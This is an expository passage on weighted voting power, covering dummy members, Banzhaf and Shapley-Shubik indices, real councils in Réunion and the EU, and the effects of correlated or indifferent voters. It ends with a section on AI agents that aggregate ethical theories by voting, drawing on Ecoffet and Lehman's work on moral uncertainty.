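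Any such figure also depends on how the weights are drawn. Boratyn and colleagues treat every division of the votes as equally likely, which is like breaking a stick at random points into one piece per member. The pieces are usually very unequal. With three members, the average shares are 61%, 28% and 11%. With n members, the smallest share averages 1/n², so the smallest member in a body of 100 has on average about 0.01% of the votes, a hundredth of an equal share.

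For three members, Boratyn and colleagues calculate how likely each of the five possible games is at every quota. The smallest member is a dummy in two of these games, one where the largest member is a dictator and one where the two largest must agree. If q is the quota as a share of the votes, the first game has a probability of 3(1 − q)². The second has a probability of 3(2q − 1)² for quotas up to two thirds and 3(1 − q)(5q − 3) for higher ones. The last column of the table gives the smallest member's average power on the normalised Banzhaf index.

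| Quota | Largest member is a dictator | Two largest must agree | Probability of a dummy | Smallest member's average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 75% | 0% | 75% | 8.3% |
| 60% | 48% | 12% | 60% | 8.5% |
| 66.7% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 6.7% |
| 75% | 19% | 56% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 3% | 45% | 48% | 16.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |

Among quotas up to about 86%, a dummy is least likely at 60%. The smallest member's average power stays below its average vote share of 11% until the quota reaches about 85%. These averages combine very different cases. At a bare majority, the smallest member has a third of the power in a quarter of bodies and none in the rest.

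Many real bodies do not let one member hold a majority. If we exclude dictatorships, a three-member body never has a dummy at a bare majority. It has a dummy half the time at a quota of two thirds, and about 70% of the time at a quota of 77%.

With four members and a bare majority, a dummy can exist without a dictator. This happens when the largest and smallest members have less than half the votes between them, because any two of the three heaviest then have a majority. A formula from Boratyn and colleagues gives the probability. The ordered shares behave like sums built from a second random division into u1, u2, u3 and u4, in which the largest share is u1 + u2/2 + u3/3 + u4/4 and the smallest is u4/4. The two add up to less than half exactly when u1 is less than a third of u3, which has a probability of 1/4. Similar calculations for five and six members give the rest of this table:

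| Members | Dictator | Dummy without a dictator | Probability of a dummy (rounded) | Probability if dictators are excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 31% | 36% | 68% | 53% |
| 6 | 19% | 40% | 59% | 50% |

As bodies grow from four to six members, dummies become less common mainly because dictators become less common. About half of the bodies without a dictator still have a dummy.

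Equal power between members with unequal weights is even more common. Béal, Deschamps and colleagues (2021) find in *Inconsistent weighting in weighted voting games* that the probability of at least one such pair rises towards 1 very quickly as the total number of votes grows. Their calculations cover bodies with two to five members.

Members with nearly equal weights usually have nearly equal power, except when the quota is close to a multiple of the average weight. *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* shows that when votes are assigned one at a time to random members, the highest Shapley-Shubik value can be roughly double the lowest at such quotas.

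### Dummies in French local councils

Real councils, whose weights are not random, can have fewer dummies than these figures suggest. In *L’évolution du pouvoir de vote des communes au sein des communautés d’agglomération*, Blancard, Lepelley and Smaoui (2020) studied the five councils through which the 24 communes of Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean, run shared services. Assuming that each commune's delegates vote together, they found no dummy communes under simple majority in 2008, 2014 or 2020.

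One reason is that French law now limits each commune to half the seats. In five of the 15 seat allocations, the largest commune had exactly half. This left it one vote short of a majority, so any other commune could supply the missing vote.

An earlier allocation did produce a dummy. In 1997, one of the councils had five communes with 15, 10, 5, 5 and 4 delegates, and a majority required 20 votes. The smallest commune, Cilaos, could be decisive only if the others supplied 16 to 19 votes. Their votes always added up to a multiple of five, so Cilaos had no power despite having 10% of the delegates. By 2008, another commune had joined with five delegates, which raised the majority to 23. Cilaos was now decisive whenever the others supplied 20 votes, and its normalised Banzhaf index rose to 10.7%, the same as that of each commune with five delegates.

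Cilaos later gained power while losing a delegate. It had 3 of 70 delegates and 2.4% of the power in 2014, and 2 delegates and 5% of the power in 2020. A majority required 36 delegates in both years. Cilaos and the largest commune, Saint-Pierre, together had 35 delegates in 2014, one short of a majority, and 36 in 2020, because Saint-Pierre had gained two.

A higher quota would create dummies in another of the councils. Its four communes had 24, 19, 3 and 2 delegates in 2020. Under simple majority, the largest commune had 70% of the power and the other three had 10% each. Blancard and colleagues say a two-thirds quota may apply to some important decisions. At that quota, the two largest communes would have to agree, and the other two would be dummies.

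A commune can also be almost a dummy. Béal and colleagues list the ten communes of Grand Pontarlier, a council in eastern France, where the town of Pontarlier has 16 of the 34 seats, Doubs has three, seven communes have two each and Vuillecin has one. A majority is 18 seats, so Vuillecin is decisive only if the others cast exactly 17 yes votes. This happens in one of the 512 ways they can vote, when all of them except Pontarlier vote yes.

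### How many votes can dummies have between them?

The dummies in a body together have fewer votes than the lightest member with any power.

To see why, take a coalition that loses without that lightest member and wins with it. Remove any dummies from the coalition, which changes neither result. Now add all the dummies instead of the lightest member. The coalition still loses, because dummies cannot turn a losing coalition into a winning one. The dummies therefore have fewer votes between them than the lightest member, whose votes were enough to make the coalition win.

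In the 1958 Council of Ministers, for example, Luxembourg had one vote and Belgium had two. In the usual account of Nassau County's 1964 board, the three dummies together had 25 votes, fewer than the 28 held by the lightest member with power.

If no member has more than 1% of the votes, all the dummies together have less than 1%, so dummies can hold only a small share of the vote in a large body without large members. But any particular small member can still be a dummy, and the limit on the dummies' combined share is weak when the members with power are large. In the 52/45/3 council, for example, the two dummies have 48% of the votes.

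### Why does power approach weight in large bodies?

With many members, the possible totals usually lie so close together that even a small block of votes can sometimes make the difference. Lionel Penrose gave an approximate formula for a member's chance of being decisive in 1952, which Lindner and Machover (2003), in *L S Penrose’s limit theorem*, write as:

Banzhaf index of i ≈ wi × √(2 ÷ (π × the sum of all members' squared weights))

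It applies to simple majority with many members, each of whom has a small share of the votes. The derivation has three steps:

- Each other member j votes yes with probability 1/2, independently of everyone else. It contributes wj votes or none, so its average contribution is wj/2 and its variance is wj²/4.
- The total yes vote of the others is the sum of many small independent contributions, so it roughly follows a bell curve. The curve's centre is half of the others' votes, and its standard deviation is about half the square root of the sum of squared weights.
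- Member i is decisive if this total falls in a range of width wi just below the quota. Under simple majority, the range is centred on the peak of the curve. The probability is therefore about wi times the height of the peak, which is the square root in the formula.

For 100 members with one vote each, the formula gives √(2/(100π)), or 7.98%. The exact answer is the chance that 50 of the other 99 members vote yes, which is 7.96%.

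The square root is the same for all members, so power is proportional to weight. A member with twice the votes has a range twice as wide and about twice the chance of being decisive. This holds only if the curve is smooth and nearly flat across the range, so the member's weight must be small compared with the standard deviation, not just the total vote.

The formula can be badly wrong for small bodies. In the Scottish Parliament of 2007, the Greens held 2 of 128 seats. The formula gives them 2.3%, but their true Banzhaf index was 18.8%, because the other parties could form only 16 combinations and the Greens' two votes completed a majority in three of them. The Liberal Democrats, with 16 seats, also had a true index of 18.8%, and for them the formula gives a close estimate of 18.3%.

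It also gives an estimate of how quickly dummies disappear as random bodies grow. With Boratyn and colleagues' random weights and a bare majority, the smallest member averages about 10 swings out of 512 in a body of ten, and about 160 out of 16,384 in a body of 15. If swings occur at random, and the smallest member sometimes has far less than its average weight, the probability of a dummy is roughly 17% with ten members and 1% with 15. These are only estimates, but the same method gives 69% for five members and 60% for six, close to the exact values of 68% and 59%.

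Power and weight are also close in several real bodies. Lindner and Machover compared them under the Treaty of Nice's voting rule for an EU Council of 27 states. Every state's normalised Banzhaf index was within 10% of its share of the weight, and its Shapley-Shubik index was within 5%. Under an alternative rule with a quota closer to half, the Banzhaf values were within 1%.

### What have mathematicians proved?

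The Shapley-Shubik index approaches each member's share of the weight under the widest range of quotas. If the members' blocks of votes are laid end to end in random order, the pivotal member is the one whose block covers the quota. When every block is short and the quota is not close to either end of the line, the chance that a given block covers the quota is close to its share of the total length.

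Abraham Neyman proved this in 1982. Kurz (2018), in *Approximating Power by Weights*, states the result in terms of the total gap between power and weight, which is the sum of the absolute differences between members' shares of power and shares of votes. The gap falls below any positive target if the largest member's share of votes is small enough and the quota is far enough from 0% and 100% relative to that share. Neyman (1988), in *Weighted Majority Games Have Asymptotic Value*, proved that the values also converge to a limit whenever a sequence of finite games approaches a game with a continuum of members.

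Lindner and Machover look at the ratio between two members' power instead. They prove that it approaches the ratio of their weights in two cases as a body grows:

- For the Shapley-Shubik index, the quota can be any fixed share of the votes. The largest member's share must shrink to zero, and all the members with the same weight as either of the two must together keep a positive share of the votes.
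- For the Banzhaf index, the quota must be half the votes. The weights must be whole numbers from a finite list, and the weights that keep recurring as members join must have no common factor greater than 1.

They conjecture that, for randomly chosen weights and quotas, the ratios converge with probability 1 for both indices, which would make the exceptions very rare.

Limit theorems do not reveal how large a body must be. Kurz gives a bound for a single game, where Δ is the largest member's share of the votes and q is the quota as a share:

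Total gap between power and weight ≤ c × Δ ÷ (the smaller of q and 1 − q)

The constant c is 2 for the nucleolus, the measure based on dividing a prize so that no coalition has a strong objection, and 4 for any index whose values could serve as weights for the same game. If nobody has more than 1% of the votes and half the votes are enough to pass a proposal, the gap is at most 4 percentage points for the nucleolus. Kurz also shows that both Δ and q are needed. At any quota and with any number of members, there are games in which the total gap is at least a third for every possible index.

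No one has proved such a bound for the Shapley-Shubik index. In *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index* (2018), Kurz conjectures that c = 5 would work, and reports that this value does work for every game with up to nine members when the game is written with its smallest whole-number weights.

The Banzhaf index has no general bound of this kind. At quotas other than half, members' shares of power may not approach their shares of weight, even if every member's share becomes tiny. Kurz's example has equal numbers of members with two votes and one vote. At a 75% quota, a two-vote member ends up with only about 1.8 times the power of a one-vote member, however large the body becomes. A member is decisive only if the others come close to the quota, which is harder when the missing member is heavy. The example disproves Kurz's conjecture in *Ready for the design of voting rules?*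 (2018) that power ratios would converge to weight ratios at every quota.

### One light member among heavier ones

As a body grows, a small member can alternate between having power and having none. Suppose one member has one vote, everyone else has two, and a simple majority decides. With 100 two-vote members, the total is 201 and a majority is 101. The one-vote member is decisive if exactly 50 of the others vote yes, which has a probability of 8%, so it has as much power as each two-vote member. With 101 two-vote members, a majority is 102. The one-vote member would be decisive only if the others cast exactly 101 yes votes, but their total is always even, so it is a dummy. Adding one more two-vote member makes it as powerful as the others again.

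Lindner and Machover use this pattern to show that Penrose's formula can fail in a body of any size. The formula predicts a chance of about 4%, halfway between the true values of 8% and zero. Their theorem for the Banzhaf index does not apply here, because the only weight that keeps recurring is 2.

The total gap between power and weight can be very small even when one member has no power. When the light member is a dummy among 101 two-vote members, the gap is only about 1 percentage point, because that member has less than half a percent of the votes.

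Adding a second one-vote member ends this powerlessness, because the other members' votes can then add up to odd totals as well as even ones. Each light member then has a chance of about 4% of being decisive, whether there are 100 or 101 two-vote members. Lindner and Machover call their counterexamples contrived. This seems fair for large bodies, but the same arithmetic can affect small ones, as it did in Luxembourg and Cilaos.

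### A few large members among many small ones

Adding members does not give the small ones power if one member is too large. A shareholder with 51% of a company's votes makes everyone else a dummy under simple majority rule, whether the remaining 49% belongs to one person or to ten thousand.

Small shareholders can be powerless even when no one owns a majority. Kurz describes a company in which three large shareholders own 35%, 34% and 17%, and small investors own the remaining 14%. Any two of the large shareholders have at least 51%, while one of them together with all the small investors has at most 49%. The small investors are therefore all dummies, however many there are and however they divide their shares. Each large shareholder has a third of the power.

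If the third shareholder sold 2% of the company to small investors, the small investors would no longer be dummies, because the largest shareholder could pass a proposal with the support of their combined 16%. But if thousands of small investors voted independently, about half of that 16% would support any proposal. Two large shareholders together would then almost always win, and one alone would almost always lose. The small investors would affect the result only if nearly all of them voted the same way.

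A large member can have nearly all the Banzhaf power with a modest share of the votes. Suppose one shareholder has 200 votes and 2,000 others have one vote each, so the large shareholder has 9% of the total. The small shareholders cast an average of 1,000 yes votes, with a standard deviation of 22. The large shareholder is decisive whenever the small shareholders cast between 901 and 1,100 yes votes, which is almost always. Each small shareholder is decisive in about one of every 1.25 million decisions. The large shareholder therefore has 99.8% of the power on the normalised Banzhaf index.

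Kurz proves that the large shareholder's share of the votes can shrink towards zero across a sequence of such companies while its normalised power approaches 100%. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, likewise find no upper limit on the ratio of large members' Banzhaf power to their share of the votes.

The Shapley-Shubik index gives the same shareholder only 10%. If the shareholders join in a random order, the large one is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 positions. It is pivotal in the 200 positions where between 901 and 1,100 others have already joined. More generally, if a member holds a share w of the votes, with w below half, and a very large number of tiny members hold the rest, that member has about w/(1 − w) of the Shapley-Shubik power.

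In bodies with several large members and many tiny ones, the Banzhaf values can jump at certain weights, which Weber calls "pitfall" points in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*. If the tiny members split evenly, a coalition of large members wins when its own votes plus half of the tiny members' votes reach the quota. A very small change in weight can push that sum across the quota and suddenly change the large members' power. Weber considers this a reason to prefer the Shapley-Shubik index.

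The two indices disagree most about the small members when the large one is just short of a majority. If one shareholder has 4,900 votes and 5,100 others have one each, nobody is a dummy. On the Shapley-Shubik index, the small shareholders together have about 4% of the power. On the Banzhaf index, each one's chance of being decisive is less than one in 10¹³⁰⁰, because the large shareholder needs only 101 supporters among 5,100 independent voters and will almost certainly have more. This estimate would be very different if small shareholders tended to vote alike.

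## What happens when the other members agree with each other or do not care?

When the other members all lean the same way, close votes are rare and a small member can seldom change the result. If it shares their leaning, it may still get what it wants almost every time. When the others do not care how a vote ends, a small but determined group can win far more often than one would expect from its size. The Banzhaf index reflects neither situation because it treats all combinations of votes as equally likely.

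### Success without influence

*Success* means that the result goes the way a member voted, whether or not its vote mattered. Under coin-flip voting, a member's chance of success depends only on its Banzhaf index, B. With probability B the member is decisive, and it then always gets the result it votes for. With probability 1 − B the others have already settled the result, and the member's own coin matches it half the time. Therefore:

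Chance of success = B + (1 − B)/2 = 1/2 + B/2

This explains why, in the 1958 Council of Ministers, the outcome matched France's vote in 42 of the 64 possible combinations of yes and no votes, and matched the vote of Luxembourg, a dummy, in 32.

Success also depends on which side a member takes. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) gives separate formulas for the two sides, again for coin-flip voting. A member who votes yes succeeds with a probability equal to the proposal's chance of passing plus B/2. For a member who votes no, it is the chance of failing plus B/2. In 1958, 14 of the 64 combinations passed a proposal, which gives these figures:

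| Member | Success when voting yes | Success when voting no | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 37.5% | 93.8% | 65.6% |
| Belgium | 31.3% | 87.5% | 59.4% |
| Luxembourg | 21.9% | 78.1% | 50% |

A proposal was about twice as likely to fail when Luxembourg voted no as it was to pass when France voted yes. Luxembourg's vote never affected the result, but the high quota made most proposals fail regardless of how Luxembourg voted.

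*Success versus decisiveness* proves that the simple link between success and influence holds under every voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely. With other patterns of voting, success and influence can move in opposite directions. For example, if three members always vote the same way under simple majority, each of them always succeeds and none is ever decisive. The paper argues that voters often care more about success than about being decisive, and that EU governments worry in particular about having a proposal imposed on them.

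Van den Brink and Steffen (2012), in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, distinguish success, where the result matches how a member voted, from *satisfaction*, where it matches what the member wanted. The two coincide if everyone votes simultaneously and sincerely. They can differ if members vote in turn and voting stops once the result is certain, because a member who never gets to vote can be satisfied but not successful.

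### Is it better to be powerful or lucky?

The political theorist Brian Barry used this question as the title of a 1980 article. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) quotes his definition of luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Barry defines decisiveness as how much that probability rises if you do try, and success is luck plus decisiveness.

Under coin-flip voting, every member of the 1958 Council had luck of 1/2, because a member would still get what it wanted half the time if somebody else filled in its vote at random. Casting its own vote added 5/32 to France's chance of success, which is half its Banzhaf index, and added nothing to Luxembourg's. *Success versus decisiveness* instead counts as luck every case in which a member succeeds without being decisive. By that definition, France's luck is 11/32, lower than Luxembourg's 1/2 even though France has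 more influence.

For Barry, a member's power is its ability to overcome opposition, so it does not grow when others happen to want the same things. Lukes and Haglund give the example that if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but not therefore more powerful.

Luck and power can produce the same results for years, and the difference appears only when interests diverge. Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea, applied this test to business owners. If they are only lucky, they cannot respond when someone challenges their interests. Dowding also argued that some groups are *systematically lucky*, because the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act.

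Lukes and Haglund object that a lasting match between a group's interests and the results is rarely just luck. Elected governments depend on a healthy economy, so business owners constrain politicians simply by running their businesses. The objection is a good one for society at large, where people can shape each other's options and beliefs. Inside a voting body, it applies only to members who can influence colleagues other than by voting. A dummy that cannot do this may succeed in every vote while the others share its wishes, but it has no protection if they change their minds.

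### How a shared leaning removes influence

Suppose 101 members have one vote each and a simple majority decides. A member is decisive when the other 100 split evenly. If each of them votes yes with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of an even split is:

C(100, 50) × p⁵⁰ × (1 − p)⁵⁰

Here C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose which 50 members vote yes.

| Chance that each other member votes yes | Chance of being decisive | Success when voting yes | Success when voting no |
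|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 54% | 54% |
| 60% | 1% | 98.3% | 2.7% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 99.999% | 0.002% |

A modest leaning has such a large effect because the formula raises p(1 − p) to the fiftieth power. Moving p from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces p(1 − p) by only 4%, but 0.96 to the fiftieth power is 0.13, so the chance of an even split falls to 13% of its earlier value. The effect is stronger in larger bodies. With 1,000 other members, the chance of an even split is 2.5% at p = 0.5 and about one in 29 billion at p = 0.6.

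The members' leaning may change from one proposal to the next. If every value of p is equally likely, as in Straffin's model of the Shapley-Shubik index, the chance of an even split is 1/101, or about 1%. Nearly all of that chance comes from the few proposals on which opinion is evenly balanced, and a single member has practically no influence on the rest.

Kirsch (2007), in *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, calculates how a shared leaning affects the margin between yes and no votes. In his *collective bias* model, a church, a tradition or a common economic interest can push all voters in the same direction, strongly on some issues and weakly or not at all on others. He suggests that a country with an influential Catholic church may have a common view on abortion but not on speed limits. Without bias, the expected margin grows with the square root of the number of voters and is about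 800 for a million voters. If the bias is equally likely to take any strength in either direction, the expected margin for the same million voters is about 500,000.

Kirsch's other model has no outside pressure, but voters prefer to side with the majority. If this preference is weak, margins still grow with the square root of the number of voters. Once the preference passes a certain threshold, margins grow in proportion to the number of voters. A small member can therefore lose nearly all its influence just because the other members prefer to side with the majority.

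A small member's influence depends on how often the others tie, and agreement within camps can make ties either certain or impossible. If the 100 others form two camps of 50 that always oppose each other, the remaining member decides every vote. If one voter then switches camps, the split becomes 51 to 49 and the remaining member can no longer change the result.

*A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) argues that decisiveness is too narrow a test of influence when members agree. In a 3–0 vote under simple majority, no member could have changed the result alone, but it would be odd to conclude that none of them helped to cause it. The paper's measure gives each member partial credit. Changing one yes to a no gives three possible 2–1 votes, and the proposal still passes in each. A given member votes yes and is decisive in two of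 the three, so its credit for the 3–0 result is 2/3.

This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility for a result. It is less useful to a member who wants to know whether its vote will make a difference, because in a 3–0 vote it does not. A dummy also gets zero on this measure.

### A determined group in an indifferent crowd

In 1946, Lionel Penrose considered a small group that always votes together among people who have no opinion and vote at random. If there are n random voters and a simple majority decides, a united group of √n members wins about 84% of the time. If each random yes vote counts as +1 and each random no vote as −1, their sum has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √n. For large n, the sum roughly follows a bell curve, as in Penrose's formula for large bodies. When the group votes yes, the proposal fails only if the random no votes outnumber the random yes votes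 by at least √n. The sum is then at least one standard deviation below its average, which happens about 16% of the time.

Among 10,000 random voters, a group of 100 that votes together has 1% of the votes and wins 84% of the time. Its chance of success is 1/2 + B/2, where B is its Banzhaf index, so its index is about 68%. Among a million random voters, a group of 1,000 has the same chance of winning with 0.1% of the votes.

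The result depends heavily on the other voters being truly indifferent. The table shows a united group's chance of passing a proposal when each of the 10,000 other voters votes yes with probability 50%, 49% or 48%.

| Size of the group | Others at 50% | Others at 49% | Others at 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 84% | 16% |
| 400 | Over 99.99% | 98% | 50% |

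At 49%, the others produce an average lead of 200 for no, so a group of 200 only makes the contest even. In a crowd of a million with the same leaning, the average lead is 20,000, and a group of 1,000 has practically no chance of overcoming it. Random variation becomes a smaller share of the vote as the crowd grows, so a united group can overcome it with a smaller share of the votes, but to overcome a steady leaning the group needs a share about as large as the leaning.

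### What if members who do not care abstain?

Members without an opinion may prefer to abstain. Felsenthal and Machover use *ternary voting games* to model rules that treat abstention as a separate choice from voting yes or no. How abstentions affect a small member depends on whether a proposal needs a majority of the votes cast or a fixed number of votes in favour.

Take the council with 52, 45 and 3 votes, and suppose a proposal passes if yes votes outnumber no votes. If everyone has to vote, the third member is a dummy. If abstention is allowed, then for each member, the other two can each vote yes, vote no or abstain, which gives nine combinations. The third member is decisive in one of them, when both others abstain. The second is decisive in the three in which the first abstains. The first is decisive in all nine, so it still controls every vote in which it takes part.

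If members are equally likely to vote for, vote against or abstain, the third member's chance of being decisive is 1/9. If each of the other two abstains only one time in ten, it is 1/100. Whenever a majority of the votes cast is enough to pass a motion, no member with a vote is a dummy, because everyone else might abstain.

A fixed quota of 51 votes removes this influence because an abstention then has the same effect as a no vote, so it creates no new cases in which the third member's votes decide the result. Requiring at least half of all votes to be cast would also make the third member a dummy again. The second and third members have only 48 votes between them, so no result would be valid without the first member, who would decide it.

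According to *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, an abstention in the EU Council of Ministers counted as a no under the main voting rule and as a yes under unanimity, while in the European Parliament it was a distinct third option. The Council required 12 votes in favour in 1958, so no number of abstentions could have given Luxembourg any influence.

The effect of indifference therefore depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose 100 people support a proposal and 10,000 do not care. If the 10,000 vote at random, the proposal has an 84% chance of passing. If they abstain, it is certain to pass when it needs only a majority of the votes cast, and certain to fail when it needs the support of more than half of all members.

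### Do real elections look like coin flips?

If voters chose between two parties by independent coin flips, large elections would be extremely close. The typical gap between the parties, as a share of the vote, would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so an electorate 100 times as large would have a gap one tenth the size.

Gelman and colleagues tested this prediction on US presidential results in every state from 1960 to 2000. They also used elections to both houses of US state legislatures, the US House of Representatives from 1896 to 1992, and the US Senate, as well as national elections in Europe from 1950 to 1998. For each set of elections, they fitted a curve in which the gap is proportional to a power of n. If votes were coin flips, the power would be −0.5. A power of 0 would mean large elections are no closer than small ones.

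For the presidential results, the best-fitting power was −0.16. In every other data set it was also closer to 0 than to −0.5, and overall the data roughly fit a power of −0.1. At that power, a single voter's chance of being decisive is almost inversely proportional to the number of voters, rather than to its square root. In 2000, California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont. A Californian's chance of deciding their own state's result would be about a sixth of a Vermonter's under the coin-flip model, but about a twenty-sixth with a power of −0.1.

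Gelman and colleagues' explanation is that voters' opinions move together. A recession or a scandal shifts opinion across a region or a whole country, so the votes in a large state do not cancel out as independent votes would. They checked this with a simulation that removed these swings. They shifted the presidential results in each congressional district so that the national vote was even, then assigned the districts to states at random to remove state and regional swings. The best-fitting exponent in the simulated elections was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that coin flips imply.

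Their second test used a forecasting model for presidential elections between 1952 and 1992, based on information available two months before each election. A voter's chance of deciding the presidency hardly varied with the size of the state. It was slightly higher in the smallest states, which get at least three electoral votes no matter how few people live there. These results contradict Banzhaf's claim in the 1960s that the Electoral College gives citizens of large states far too much power.

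Gelman and colleagues show that recounts and lawsuits after a very close election make almost no difference to the probability that a single vote changes the result, even with millions of voters. In a disputed range around 50%, each extra vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of being declared the winner. Added up over that range, these small increases give a vote the same probability of changing the result as it would have if it mattered only by breaking an exact tie.

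The study by Gelman and colleagues is strong evidence against Penrose's square-root rule for sharing out power in an international assembly. They conclude that votes in proportion to population are basically fair. But their data come from mass elections, not councils, so the data do not show how often a minister with a given number of votes is decisive, which depends on how often governments agree.

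### The dispute over ignoring preferences and procedure

In 1999, the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis argued against using power indices for the European Union at all. According to *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, a reply to them, their main objections were that the indices leave out both the members' preferences and the complicated procedure in which the Commission, the Council and the Parliament all take part.

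Preferences can matter more than the voting rule. The members of the 48/37/15 council have equal power under the rule. Suppose their preferences lie on a left-right scale, with the smallest member always in the middle, and every proposal divides the scale into supporters on one side and opponents on the other. The smallest member then agrees with the outer two whenever they agree with each other and decides the outcome whenever they don't, so it is always on the winning side. The member with 48 votes loses whenever the other two both disagree with it.

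Felsenthal and Machover reply that such patterns rarely last and that it would be wrong to write temporary alliances into a constitution. Britain and Spain might be far apart on fishing but close on another issue, and governments change. The method can also handle procedures with more than a single vote in the Council, because a model can combine several voting bodies into one larger rule.

Moberg, who had practical experience of the EU, made a related complaint that the Council usually negotiates until it reaches a consensus, or at least a sufficient majority, so the final vote is often almost a formality. Felsenthal and Machover answer that the negotiations amount to a series of informal polls, and that everyone knows what the formal rule would require. This is plausible, but it does not show that members' influence over a negotiation matches their Banzhaf values.

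Garrett and Tsebelis also asked why countries would ever vote as a bloc if they lost power by doing so. The normalised Banzhaf values of four Mediterranean countries in the 15-member Council totalled about 32%, but a bloc of all four would have had only 25%. Felsenthal and Machover have the better argument, because the normalised figures don't show the bloc's actual influence. The bloc would have been decisive in 35.5% of cases, while Italy, the largest of the four, was decisive in 11.3% on its own.

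Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt proposed a way to include preferences. They give each member a favourite policy, which can vary at random, and calculate how far the result is from it on average. They then compare this distance with that of a dummy:

Strategic power = (dummy's average distance − member's average distance) ÷ dummy's average distance

*Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* proves that this measure equals the Banzhaf index multiplied by a constant if favourites, proposals and the status quo are all random and no policy has a special position. With more information about preferences, the measure can describe actual rather than a priori power, but in practice it is hard to know which policies and probabilities to use. Outside the symmetric case, it can also mix influence with luck, since a member can be close to the results just because others want the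 same thing.

The main defence of a priori power is that it describes the voting rule and does not predict votes. In 1995, the four largest EU countries had 10 votes each in the Council. This gave them equal standing under the rule, although nobody expected them to have the same diplomatic skill or allies. Felsenthal and Machover add that a priori power is a useful baseline for measuring how much alliances change a member's influence. It is also their best estimate for the distant future, because nobody knows what the members will want then.

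Max Albert objects to the assumption behind this estimate, that possibilities are equally likely if there is no reason to favour any of them. Felsenthal and Machover concede that it can lead to contradictions when there are infinitely many possibilities, but consider it safe for a finite list of distinct ones, such as the 64 ways six states can vote. Dennis Leech defends equal counting without this assumption, arguing that every combination deserves the same weight because each member has the right to vote as it chooses.

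Gelman and colleagues answer that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes equally. A model can treat every voter the same way and still let neighbours tend to vote alike. They accept that a rule should not depend on current party loyalties, but think the assumptions behind it should be right on average. Their objection is a serious problem for anyone who uses a coin-flip model of voting to decide how many votes a country should get, because large electorates have shown the same pattern for decades. It matters less to someone who only wants to know what a rule allows.

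Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, treat the voting rule and the members' behaviour as separate inputs, both needed to calculate how often a member is decisive. Behaviour makes no difference for a dummy or a dictator, but any other member's chance of being decisive can range from 0 to 1, depending on how the others vote.

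## Can an AI's values be treated as members of a voting body?

It depends on how the AI combines its values. If they settle each decision by a weighted vote with a fixed quota, a weak value can be a dummy, meaning that it never changes the outcome, whatever the other values favour. If the AI instead adds up how strongly each value favours each option, a weak value can still tip a close decision. If it chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on all its values, nearly every value has some effect. Researchers have proposed several models of agents with many separate values or motives, but most do not use a quota. It is also unclear whether trained AI systems have separate values with fixed weights.

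### Ethical theories that vote

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) presents the most literal version of this idea, using simple learning agents whose actions depend on votes among ethical theories. Each theory's *credence*, the designer's degree of belief that it is correct, works like a voting weight. The agents move around small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent redirects it towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only people the agent harms by acting and so favours doing nothing.

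In the first method, *Nash voting*, each theory is a separate learner with the same budget of votes, which it can cast for or against any action. The agent multiplies the votes by the theories' credences and takes the action with the highest total. In the basic trolley problem, the agent always took the action preferred by the theory with the higher credence, however many people were on the track. Each theory had a reason to cast all its votes for its favourite action, even if it preferred it only slightly. The result was the same as in a majority vote between two members of unequal weight, where the larger is a dictator and the smaller a dummy.

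The stakes began to matter when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing how many people the second would involve. A theory could then save its votes in a minor case for a later one that might be more serious.

The second method, *variance voting*, involves no tactical voting. It divides each theory's actual scores for the available actions by the typical spread of that theory's scores, multiplies them by the agent's credence in the theory, and adds the results across theories. With this method, the agent became more willing to redirect the trolley as X rose, even when it faced only one decision.

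A variant with three options shows another difference:

| Theory | Push a large man onto the track | Redirect the trolley towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Redirecting the trolley is no theory's first choice, but it is a reasonable compromise when X is large. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting chose it only when the theories had trained without information about which opponent they would face. Variance voting chose it whenever the two credences were fairly close.

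But variance voting also has a flaw. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological theory. The agent never took this action, yet adding it often changed the agent's choice from redirecting the trolley to doing nothing.

To simplify, suppose the agent only ever faces the case with ten people on the track, and has 60% credence in utilitarianism. With two options, each theory's scores have the same spread after rescaling, so utilitarianism wins. Adding the doomsday option widens the range of utilitarian scores so much that, after rescaling, the gap between harming one person and harming ten shrinks to 0.06 units. The deontological gap is 0.22, so utilitarianism would need a credence of about 77% to win. A component's influence under this method therefore depends on which options are available, including ones that no component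 favours.

### Values that bid, bargain or pool

Ecoffet and Lehman chose their agents' theories and credences themselves. Later models describe agents that learn their values, and most are less precise about how those values combine.

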